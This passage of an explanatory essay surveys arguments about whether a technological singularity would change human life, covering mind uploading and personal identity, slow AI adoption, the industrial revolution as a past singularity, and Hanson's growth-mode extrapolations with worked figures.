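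Chalmers splits the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. To answer the first, he imagines surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The man's behaviour never changes, so he goes on saying that he is conscious. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have taken him from full consciousness to none. If it faded, he might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset looked as red as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that the man would stay conscious throughout.

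The argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant that a neuron does. It is also unlikely to persuade someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious. Such a person would expect the man to keep talking about sunsets even if he no longer experienced them, because the devices would produce the same speech.

Even a conscious copy of someone might be a different person. Chalmers supposes that a scanner uploads Dave without harming his brain, leaving two people, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain exists, it's odd to think that he would have been Dave if the scanner had destroyed that brain. So destructive uploading seems to kill Dave and create a replacement.

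Chalmers then gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. No single operation seems enough to kill him, so the person at the end should still be Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant one.

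The conclusions conflict, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong. An optimist can say that Dave survives twice in the first case, as both BioDave and DigiDave. A pessimist can say that Dave survives the second case because of its intermediate stages, which instant uploading leaves out. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. He would happily choose the gradual method. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement has no better claim to preserve identity than scan-and-copy. A pessimist could agree with them and conclude that both methods kill.

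Philosophers disagree about a closely related case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

If the pessimists are right, uploading would kill every human who was scanned, so it would not lift any limit for people now alive. The world might still fill with software people who never aged and had as many bodies as they liked, and that world would easily count as posthuman by Bostrom's thresholds.

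### Changed or left behind

Vinge noticed a related problem with very long life. In the 1998 discussion he wrote that he could imagine living for a thousand years, or ten thousand, but that to live for a million he would have to "become something greater", which he did not object to. The roboticist Hans Moravec, an early champion of uploading, also expected immortals to keep replacing parts of themselves to stay competitive. He wrote that "we must die bit by bit", until our present memories and interests end up in a dusty archive.

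The political scientist Charles Rubin quotes this passage in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, and asks who "we" are supposed to be. A machine descended from him would have different senses, memory and interests. Rubin concludes that the enthusiasts are promising the benefits of immortality to "beings who will not be there to enjoy them". On his account, such a future would not change the human condition, because no humans would be left.

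Bostrom takes seriously the worry that becoming posthuman could end the existence of the person who changes. The composer Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but it doesn't follow that Bloggs should want to become Haydn, because he would have to lose all his memories, aims and habits, and would then no longer exist. Bostrom replies that a person could become posthuman without losing these things, especially if she chose each step freely, the changes came gradually and she kept her old relationships.

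Bostrom gives a similar reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argues that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years because too few memories and plans would connect the beginning with the end. He says that old people often remember their youth well, and that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries. He adds that adults remember nothing of early infancy and infants make no plans for middle age, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

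Rubin uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. He has only other people's word that the baby in an old photograph is him, and he expects the link between a human and a machine successor to be at least as weak. Bostrom's argument is stronger, since few people regard growing up as a death. But a child grows up among adults who have done the same and can guide her. The first people to redesign their minds would have no such guides, and they might not be able to tell in advance which changes they would regret.

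The answer probably depends on the kind of change. A man who stopped ageing would still be human, so the human condition would have changed for him, while a mind that had merged with a thousand others and forgotten its life on Earth would no longer be in that condition at all. The change would also affect people who stayed as they were. If a woman died at 85 while her neighbours stayed young, she would have lived as long as her grandmother did, but her death would now be either a choice or an injustice.

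Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, took an extreme position in 1998, when he was a teenager. He argued that people imagine life after the singularity by changing one thing and leaving everything else at its default. Those defaults depend on evolution, on physics at the everyday scale, and on how mortal beings compete and cooperate. "None of these principles survive," he wrote, because a superintelligence could override evolution and find better uses for matter than everyday objects such as basketballs. He expected human bodies and human society to disappear. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

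The case for deep change does not depend on a claim as strong as Yudkowsky's. If people merely stopped ageing, one basic limit on human life would have changed radically, even if they still fell in love, quarrelled about money and had accidents. Yudkowsky's claim would also undermine the hopes of people like Kurzweil, because looking forward to a thousand years of life means assuming that there would still be distinct persons and that they would still care about staying alive, and these are default assumptions too. A weaker version of his warning is useful, which is that someone who imagines a thousand-year life should not assume that marriage, ambition and friendship would stay as they are.

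### What would remain of mortality

Rubin also believes that people would lose something valuable if they escaped their limits. He thinks love, courage and charity are "inseparable from human finitude", and it is hard to see how a being that nothing could harm would be brave. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had answered this kind of objection in the 1998 discussion. He called the idea that life is sweet only because it ends "cowed consolation", fit for prisoners who have given up hope of escape, and asked whether, by the same reasoning, some people must be slaves for others to enjoy their freedom. Broderick accepted that some people would waste a very long life and that others would find it unbearable and kill themselves. But he thought that much of the present lifespan is wasted too, since someone who lives to 100 spends perhaps a quarter of that time learning the basics and another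 quarter or more in failing health.

Broderick explains why people might praise death even if it were bad for them. This does not prove that death is bad, because people can have poor motives for a true belief. But there is some evidence that people do not accept an ordinary lifespan very firmly. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said that living to 100 or more would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol.

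In any case, people who never aged would still have accidents. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, expects something like a bus to kill each of them long before the universe ends. Suppose that their yearly risk of dying was one in 10,000, which would give them a life expectancy of 10,000 years. The chance of surviving for t years would then be about

e^(−t/10,000).

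About one person in ten would die within the first thousand years, and half within 7,000. The chance of living for a million years would be less than one in 10^43. People would still need courage, perhaps more than they do now, because a firefighter entering a burning house would be risking thousands of years of life instead of a few decades.

However, hardly anyone would see death approaching, because people would no longer decline with age. If the risk of death were the same at every age, a mother and her son would be equally likely to die first. When one spouse died, the other could expect to live another 10,000 years.

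Births would change even more. A steady population of eight billion people with a life expectancy of 10,000 years would have only 800,000 births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. Unless the population kept growing and people kept finding room for it, Arendt's natality would almost disappear from everyday life, and most people would rarely meet a child.

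## The case that human life would stay recognisably the same

Many people doubt that the singularity would fundamentally change human life. Some think powerful technologies always replace old troubles with new ones. Others think societies absorb even the greatest inventions slowly. Still others expect superintelligence soon but think people will go on caring about the same things. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they rest on different evidence, and any one of them could be right even if the others were wrong.

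### New problems for old

In *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, published on io9 in 2010, the science journalist Annalee Newitz argued that new technologies bring new troubles. Newitz had met an enthusiast who claimed that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring sublime ecstasy, and thought such people pictured the future as "the present on steroids". Newitz considered history a better guide, because people had already lived through technologies that must have seemed just as miraculous.

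One of Newitz's examples is penicillin, which cured diseases that had killed people for centuries. But bacteria evolved resistance, and in the long term the drug "wound up leaving us just as vulnerable to disease". Another is the factory. Some reformers of the late eighteenth century believed that industry would solve every social problem. Fifty years later Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester and found that pollution and overcrowding had wrecked people's lives.

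*Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century* (1999), by Gregory Armstrong and two colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compiles death records that can be used to check the claim about penicillin. Infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 36 in 1980. The rate then rose, largely because of AIDS, to a peak of 63 in 1995, which was still less than a tenth of the 1900 rate.

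Penicillin explains only part of the decline. The rate had already dropped to 283 by 1937, before doctors had the drug, probably in large part because of cleaner water and better housing and food. But over the next fifteen years, as sulfa drugs and then antibiotics came into use, the rate fell by 8.2 per cent a year, about three times as fast as before.

Resistant bacteria have undone some of this progress. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, a 2024 study in The Lancet, estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have lived if drugs had worked against the same bacteria. Counting everyone who died of a resistant infection raises the figure to 4.71 million. In a world of 7.9 billion people, those are rates of 14 and 60 deaths per 100,000. Both are far below the American rate of 797, although world and American figures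 aren't strictly comparable.

So Newitz's "just as vulnerable" is wrong, and antibiotic resistance alone could hardly make it right. A patient whose infection resists every drug is roughly as badly off as someone with the same infection in 1930. If all antibiotics failed, people would also lose much of the surgery and cancer treatment that depends on them, but they would keep their vaccines and clean water. Newitz is right that people must now keep finding new drugs, a problem their great-grandparents didn't have.

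The same objection applies to the argument in general. New problems cancel out old ones only if they are about as bad, and often they aren't. Even Nordmann (2008), a scathing critic of the singularity, points out in *Singular Simplicity* that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent from the 1880s to the 1960s. Parents in 1960 had new worries, but far fewer of them lost a child.

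Manchester is a better example for Newitz, because the people harmed by the change were often not the ones who gained from it. An article from the IMF (2025) describes how demand for weavers and their wages rose at first. Then machines took over weaving too, and Engels found hand-loom weavers working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. Later generations gained a great deal from industry, but only after these weavers had died.

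Newitz doesn't claim that life stays the same. Newitz writes that it is only a slight exaggeration to say we no longer live on the planet of 1750, and that our ancestors wanted different things than we do. Newitz also says that anyone who lived forever would have to become a creature so different that "living forever" would no longer mean the same thing. These points imply deep change. Newitz is arguing against the belief in a future without problems, which Vinge, for one, never held.

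The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes a more careful version of the argument in *Human Being @ Risk* (2013). He denies that technology could reduce vulnerability to zero. People are vulnerable because they have bodies, care about things and depend on one another, and technology changes how they are vulnerable. A town that builds a dyke, for example, is safer from ordinary floods but becomes exposed to engineering mistakes. Someone who moved their mind into a computer would no longer have to worry about cancer, but would have to worry about power cuts, faulty software and whoever owned the machine. Coeckelbergh therefore thinks people should ask which vulnerabilities they would rather have.

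Coeckelbergh is almost certainly right that nobody will become invulnerable, but that doesn't show that future lives would be recognisably human, since jellyfish and banks are vulnerable too. The man in the computer has escaped the ageing of his one body, but the computer's owners now have power over him, so both his basic limits and his standing have changed. Coeckelbergh's argument does suggest that one basic limit, dependence on others, would survive in some form.

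The futurist Jamais Cascio, in *Not Giving Up* (2011), predicts that future technologies will make us "neither inhuman nor posthuman". He argues that people and their tools have shaped each other for hundreds of thousands of years, so what it means to be human changes with the tools. But if the definition is that flexible, no technology could ever make people posthuman. Arendt also thought that emigrants to another planet would still be human, but she expected their condition to change radically.

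### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, was sure that machines would one day be as intelligent as people, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost at once and change the world within days or weeks. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. A machine that thought like a person, only much faster, would still need money, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments and work with organisations that moved at their own pace. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

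A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that machines can speed up a share s of the work on a project without limit but can't speed up the rest at all. The rest takes 1 − s of the original time, so the whole project can go at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. If thinking takes up half the time, even infinitely fast thinkers can only double the pace. If it takes up nine tenths, they can raise the pace tenfold.

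The formula rules out infinitely fast progress as long as some of the work stays slow. But it still allows a great deal of change, since at ten times the usual pace people would get a century's progress in a decade. Machines might also shorten the slow part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions the possibility that advanced systems will solve the problems of their own deployment and learn on the job, which existing AI cannot do.

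More disagreed with Vinge mainly about how long the change would take, and never argued that people would stay as they were. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer union of people and machines, and said he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller argument about such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because each step in the process has its own speed limit. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to start using them. Organisations, laws and habits then have to change so that people can use the products well.

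Turning a method into a product can take years when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because every round of practice had to be safe. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

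Changing an organisation can take even longer. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed people.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay with AI. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), 21 per cent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in late 2025, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

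AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. In May 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Yet AI's effect on jobs was still modest that autumn, even in call centres, where much of the work is answering routine questions, which chatbots do well. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. At that rate, it would take about 35 years to halve.

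These figures may understate the effect, because the industry had grown for more than a decade before the peak and might have kept growing without chatbots. Revelio Labs also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But chatbots have not emptied call centres so far, and the industry's association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

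All this supports the view that societies absorb AI slowly, but it doesn't show how deeply AI will eventually change them. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, history suggests a long delay even if AI proves transformative. Someone looking only at the productivity statistics of 1900, for example, would have concluded that electricity was a disappointment.

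Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow change can be deep. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and joke that only Silicon Valley could consider their view sceptical. Narayanan summed up the prospects for labour on a slide: "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." The two expect people to spend more and more of their working time telling machines what to do and checking the results, and compare this to the shift from manual labour to supervising machinery, which they describe as a near-total redefinition of work.

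Their 2026 work puts more weight on the first half of that sentence. In their 2025 guide they wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improving machines. By July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers to take the possibility seriously. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that his framework would hold unless something like self-improvement broke the pattern. He also said that the jobs of the future would be radically different. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called for serious reform of institutions so that they could keep serving their purpose.

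A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* imagines the machines in this account as something like C-3PO, the harmless robot in *Star Wars*. If millions of such robots lived among us, few people would call the result normal, even if the change had taken fifty years.

### Who would stay in charge

The most important claim in *AI as Normal Technology* for human standing is that people can and will keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans owe their power to their tools and knowledge. They regard AI as another tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who are using it. They also think few tasks are like chess, where someone with a good program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They predict AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections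 or persuading people to act against their own interests.

These predictions are specific enough to test, which is rare in this debate. But the results of 2026 suggest that more tasks are like chess than predicted, and these now seem to include some parts of research mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep people in control for commercial reasons, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. This reason gets weaker as the machines get better. A bank that employs someone to check a machine's decisions saves money as long as she catches expensive errors. If she goes a year without finding one, the bank has a good reason to cut her job. They recognise part of the problem, saying that a person who has to approve every decision tends either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less careful competitor, and they put more trust in audits,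 monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Such measures might well prevent accidents, but they wouldn't necessarily give most people a say in what the machines were used for.

People who fear gradual disempowerment also have slow adoption in mind. *Why do we need social singularity?* discusses the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heated water that fails to notice the danger in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people, unlike the frog, can turn down the heat. They call their view a prescription as much as a prediction. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) add that replacing workers is only one direction AI could take, and that researchers could put more effort into machines that make teams of people more capable. If they are right, people could keep their standing, but only by deciding to and acting in time.

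Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, is more confident that societies can absorb shocks, though he thinks AI also carries a small risk of a real break. He reviews upheavals including writing, printing, the Black Death, industry and nuclear weapons, and concludes that none of them was a true singularity, because new laws and institutions eventually made each one manageable. His list also includes the exchange of people, crops and germs that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. The world as a whole absorbed this exchange, but in many parts of the Americas imported diseases and conquest killed most of the population and destroyed their societies. A change that looks manageable in a history of the world can still be catastrophic for the people it reaches first. Humans also ran the new institutions in all these cases, and they might not after a singularity.

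### What people would still care about

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already started. But he thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this was a low bar, since people did all of that in 1000 BCE.

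Mowshowitz's reply partly supports Altman. If these pleasures survived the growth of empires, several plagues and industrialisation, they are probably hard to get rid of. But an observer who judged by them would also have concluded that none of those events made much difference. Altman doesn't rely much on them, since he goes on to say that in other very important ways the 2030s are likely to be unlike any earlier time.

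Altman also describes how quickly people get used to things. They marvel when a machine writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects life during the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable", and he may be right, but people can get used to large changes too, as his own example shows. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think modern office workers had fake jobs and were playing games to amuse themselves, though the workers find their lives perfectly ordinary.

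Whether life would be recognisable depends on who is looking. The farmer would recognise a wedding, a funeral or two brothers quarrelling over their father's house, but he wouldn't know what a pension adviser was. By this test, life after the singularity could be strange to us in many ways and still contain much that we would recognise immediately.

Even that depends on human brains staying roughly as they are. Altman thinks many people will choose to live much as they do now, but that some will probably "plug in" to computers. He suggests that high-capacity brain-computer interfaces could come within about a decade. Bostrom expects people to adjust their own attachments, and someone who could do that might not go on loving his family just because people always have.

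Altman's best argument is that humans are made to care about other people and what they think and do, but don't care very much about machines. If this is true and stays true, people will go on needing one another even when machines do everything better, which would protect an important part of their standing. But his claim is less certain than he makes it sound. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. Many people evidently can become attached to a machine, though nobody yet knows how often such attachments will replace human ones.

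Humans could go on caring about the same things and still not direct their own affairs, which is the other part of standing. Enslaved people in the American South loved their children, but their owners could sell those children. Gorillas still play and look after their young, but they do so in parks that exist only because humans allow it. People might likewise swim in lakes for another thousand years without any say in whether the lakes remain.

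Altman seems to understand that a good future depends on more than people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. He wants developers to make sure that AI systems do what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone, so that no person, company or country has too much control of it.

### If the conclusion is wrong

Even if people in 2200 had almost nothing in common with people today, others would have to live through the years in between, with ordinary bodies and families, under laws written for different circumstances. The weavers of Manchester did not live to share the wealth that industrial society brought their descendants. For most people now alive, what happens to wages, hospitals and elections during the transition could matter more than what comes after it.

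People would have the most influence over the change while it was under way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI brings its benefits and harms when people put it to use, so voters, companies and courts have many chances to intervene after a laboratory has built something new. They would have these chances even if the change were deep, provided it took years and people still had the power to intervene.

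## The case that such a change has already happened

Some historians and economists think at least one past upheaval changed human life about as deeply as the singularity would, so people in industrial countries already live after such a change. People who expect life to stay familiar often point to the same upheavals, but as evidence that humanity has come through great change before.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it as the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. He introduces the post as a "semi-crank pet notion".

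### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi lists what writers expect of a singularity and finds that each item has already happened. One expectation is that technology will grow exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses fail to extrapolate it. The nineteenth century easily fits this description. William Stanley Jevons, one of the best economists of his day, warned in 1865 that Britain's growth could not last because its cheap coal would run out. He did not foresee the extent to which oil would replace coal.

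A singularity should also transform human life in a disorienting way, including people's surroundings, habits of thought and the organisation of society. By 1851 more people in England and Wales lived in towns than in the country, which had probably never happened in a large country before. A singularity should also abolish age-old limits of space and time. The coach from London to Edinburgh took about ten days in the 1750s, while the train in 1900 took less than nine hours.

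The next item, that people embraced the fusion of humanity and machines, is weaker. Mill hands worked at the pace of a steam engine, and a few artists celebrated the idea of a mechanical man, but people still had the same kind of body as before.

Shalizi's argument depends most on the last two items. Writers about the singularity imagine vast, inhuman systems that process information, control people and keep expanding until they draw in most of the world. Shalizi thinks the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, both public and private, are already such systems. These systems treat people "like straw dogs", ritual objects that worshippers in ancient China honoured during a ceremony and then threw away. He writes of a "drive" to expand but apologises for the word, because the systems have no purposes. They calculate constantly but are not intelligent in the way people are.

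A follower of Vinge would object that the list omits the main item, a mind more intelligent than humans. Shalizi more or less grants this when he denies that markets and bureaucracies are intelligent in the ordinary sense. Humans made nearly all the inventions of the nineteenth century. If a technological singularity means the creation of superior minds, the industrial revolution was not one, though it could still have been an equally deep phase change.

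### When it ended, if it did

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), the economic historian Brad DeLong agrees with Shalizi and adds the history missing from Shalizi's blog post. He argues that before about 1800, economies changed little over a century. A historian had to look at 500 years or more to see economic change, and even then saw mostly recurring cycles. Since about 1750 the economy has changed so quickly that it has driven the rest of history.

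DeLong's main example is work. Throughout human history, most people have hunted, farmed, spun, dug or built. In the richest cities, few people now do such work, and those who do mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse and entertain one another, add to scientific knowledge, or carry out the "complicated symbolic interactions" that distribute status and power. Few of them make necessities, because there are already enough for everyone.

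This is good evidence that circumstances changed enormously for some people. But DeLong calls the new world only half-made. When he wrote, only a tenth of the world's population lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and many people lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a singularity ended in 1918.

In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason agrees with Shalizi about when the singularity happened. Mason would change only one term in the checklist, replacing "self-regulating market system" with "Capital". Mason adds that innovation had been slower over the previous half-century than in any other 50-year period since the end of the eighteenth century.

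Shalizi has since moved closer to DeLong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that the singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage of the "Long Industrial Revolution". This version is easier to defend, since most of the world's people were still farmers in 1918. But if the change is still going on, nobody can say the largest part of it is over.

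### Prices, grain and language models

Shalizi and Farrell's view of AI comes from earlier work with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argues that large models belong with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and elections, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. It argues that people misunderstand the models when they see them as intelligent agents in the making.

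A price is one member of this family. If a flood closes a tin mine, the price of tin rises, and a factory owner on another continent uses less tin without hearing of the flood. The price condenses many facts into one number and leaves out nearly all the detail. A census category or an election result does something similar. On this account, a large language model summarizes an enormous body of text, and people can question the summary in ordinary language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

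Summaries can hurt people by leaving out information. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades. This made trade much easier because buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But the owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and they kept the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain what was wrong with a system whose rules looked purely technical.

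Farrell and colleagues point out that markets, bureaucracies and print were central to the social transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so AI might have very large effects too, even if it is something of the same kind.

Their claim that models lack the human capacity to discover new things has held up less well. They wrote in early 2025, before AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A defender could reply that markets also produce results no participant knew, such as the right price for tin after a flood. That is fair, but it makes the boundary between a social technology and an agent less clear. The four saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day learn about the world and set new goals as people do, though they thought existing systems were very far from it.

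### Systems that consist of people

The main reply to Shalizi is that markets and bureaucracies stop without people. In March 1920 the German nationalist Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with rebel troops. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, workers went on strike, and his government collapsed within days. Shalizi acknowledges that the systems he describes consist of human minds and bodies. Anyone who wants to run an inhuman bureaucracy therefore needs a great many people to cooperate, and they can refuse.

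An AI system that did the work of the clerks and the bank staff would remove this check, which is the central fear in the literature on gradual disempowerment. The future change would then differ in kind from the industrial one, even if the two looked similar to people with little power.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace officials so completely. They argue that much of officials' work is choosing between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. During the Depression, for example, an American jobs agency had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and spending that would help the unemployed immediately. A machine can find the best way to reach a stated goal, but there is no agreed method for deciding how much of one goal to give up for another.

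This is a good argument against expecting a machine to find the correct answer to such questions. But human officials decide them without an agreed method, and a government could let a machine do the same if it was willing to accept the results. The choices would still be political, but people would not necessarily keep making them.

Being needed also protects people only as a group. In Maoist China, provincial officials reported much larger harvests than farmers had brought in. The central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The state could not have existed without farmers, yet it treated millions of them as expendable. Shalizi is right that something inhuman already has great power over individuals, but industry did not make humanity as a whole unnecessary.

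### Hanson's three growth modes

Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, also thinks that such changes have already happened, but he uses them to predict another. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he calls the industrial revolution "worthy of the name 'singularity'" and finds at least one earlier case, the beginning of farming.

Hanson's evidence is a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a paper he revised in 2000. It uses 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. Because nobody kept accounts for most of that time, DeLong had worked backwards from population, assuming that when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, twice as many people produce about twice as much. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with genetic estimates that start with about 10,000 human ancestors.

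He then treated history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady interval. Each mode contributes a quantity that grows exponentially. If x is the contribution of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a controls how the two combine. When a is 1, they simply add up. When a is large, the total is close to whichever is bigger, so the new mode takes over suddenly. When a is between 0 and 1, each mode makes the other more productive and the changeover is slow. Hanson chose the values that brought the logarithm of the model's output as close as possible to the logarithms of the estimates. This means that an error of 10 per cent counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950.

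The best fit has three growth modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years under fully developed industry. The change to farming was sharp (a = 2.4), perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry was more gradual (a = 0.094), as better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better tools for farms.

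The figure of 6.3 years is surprising, because twentieth-century output doubled only about every 15 years. Hanson attributes the difference to a gradual changeover, in which the industrial mode overtakes the older one only in about 2020. If so, growth should have been speeding up. But according to figures that David Roodman compiled for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, world output took the 19 years from 2000 to 2019 to double. That is growth of less than 4 per cent a year, whereas doubling every 6.3 years would require nearly 12 per cent.

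Hanson also tested what his method would have predicted from data up to 1900. A plain sum of four exponentials gave a 35-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode model gave only 22-fold.

### The extrapolation in numbers

If there is to be a fourth mode, the past ones offer a guess at its speed. Let F be the doubling time under farming and I the doubling time under industry. The change from one to the other made growth F/I times as fast. If the next change brings the same speed-up, the new doubling time will be

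I ÷ (F/I) = I²/F.

Output doubled every 909 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era, a speed-up of about 60-fold. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months, making output 16 times as large after a year. At the twentieth-century pace, that much growth took 60 years.

Since I is squared, the answer depends heavily on which industrial doubling time goes into the formula:

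| Industrial doubling time | Speed-up over farming | Next doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 years (2000 to 2019) | about 48-fold | just under 5 months | nearly 6-fold |
| 15 years (twentieth century) | about 60-fold | 3 months | about 16-fold |
| 6.3 years (Hanson's fitted value) | about 144-fold | 16 days | about 8-million-fold |

In the last row, there would be 23 doublings in a year, nearly as many as in the previous two million years according to the model. The first row would also be astonishing, but the two rows differ by a factor of more than a million, and the only difference in method is the choice of one number.

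Hanson's forecasts vary for similar reasons. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told an email list to expect a doubling time between one month and four years. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, gave 7 to 16 days. The *IEEE Spectrum* article gives a week to a month, although its starting doubling time of 15 years and speed-up of 60- to 250-fold imply about three weeks to three months. The abstract of a later version of the growth paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* considers the same three eras but predicts only double-digit annual growth, with output doubling every few years.

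Hanson also proposes a cause for this kind of growth, since arithmetic alone can't show that it is possible. He argues that human labour is the one thing the economy is always short of. When he wrote in 2004, people received about 70 per cent of world income for their work, so even a miraculous new energy source would remove only a small part of the total cost of production. Machines have mostly made workers more productive, and growth has remained tied to the number of workers, who take about twenty years to raise. If machines could do nearly everything people do, factories could produce new workers as fast as the economy needed them.

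The programmer Hal Finney, who forwarded the 2004 essay to an email list, noticed a tension with another of Hanson's papers. In that paper, Hanson concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that no single invention was likely to push it quickly into very fast growth. The two positions are compatible if machines that replace workers are different enough from machines that help them. But machines that replace workers would also need power stations, mines and permits, which could keep growth far below a doubling every two weeks.

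### Doubts about the data and the curve

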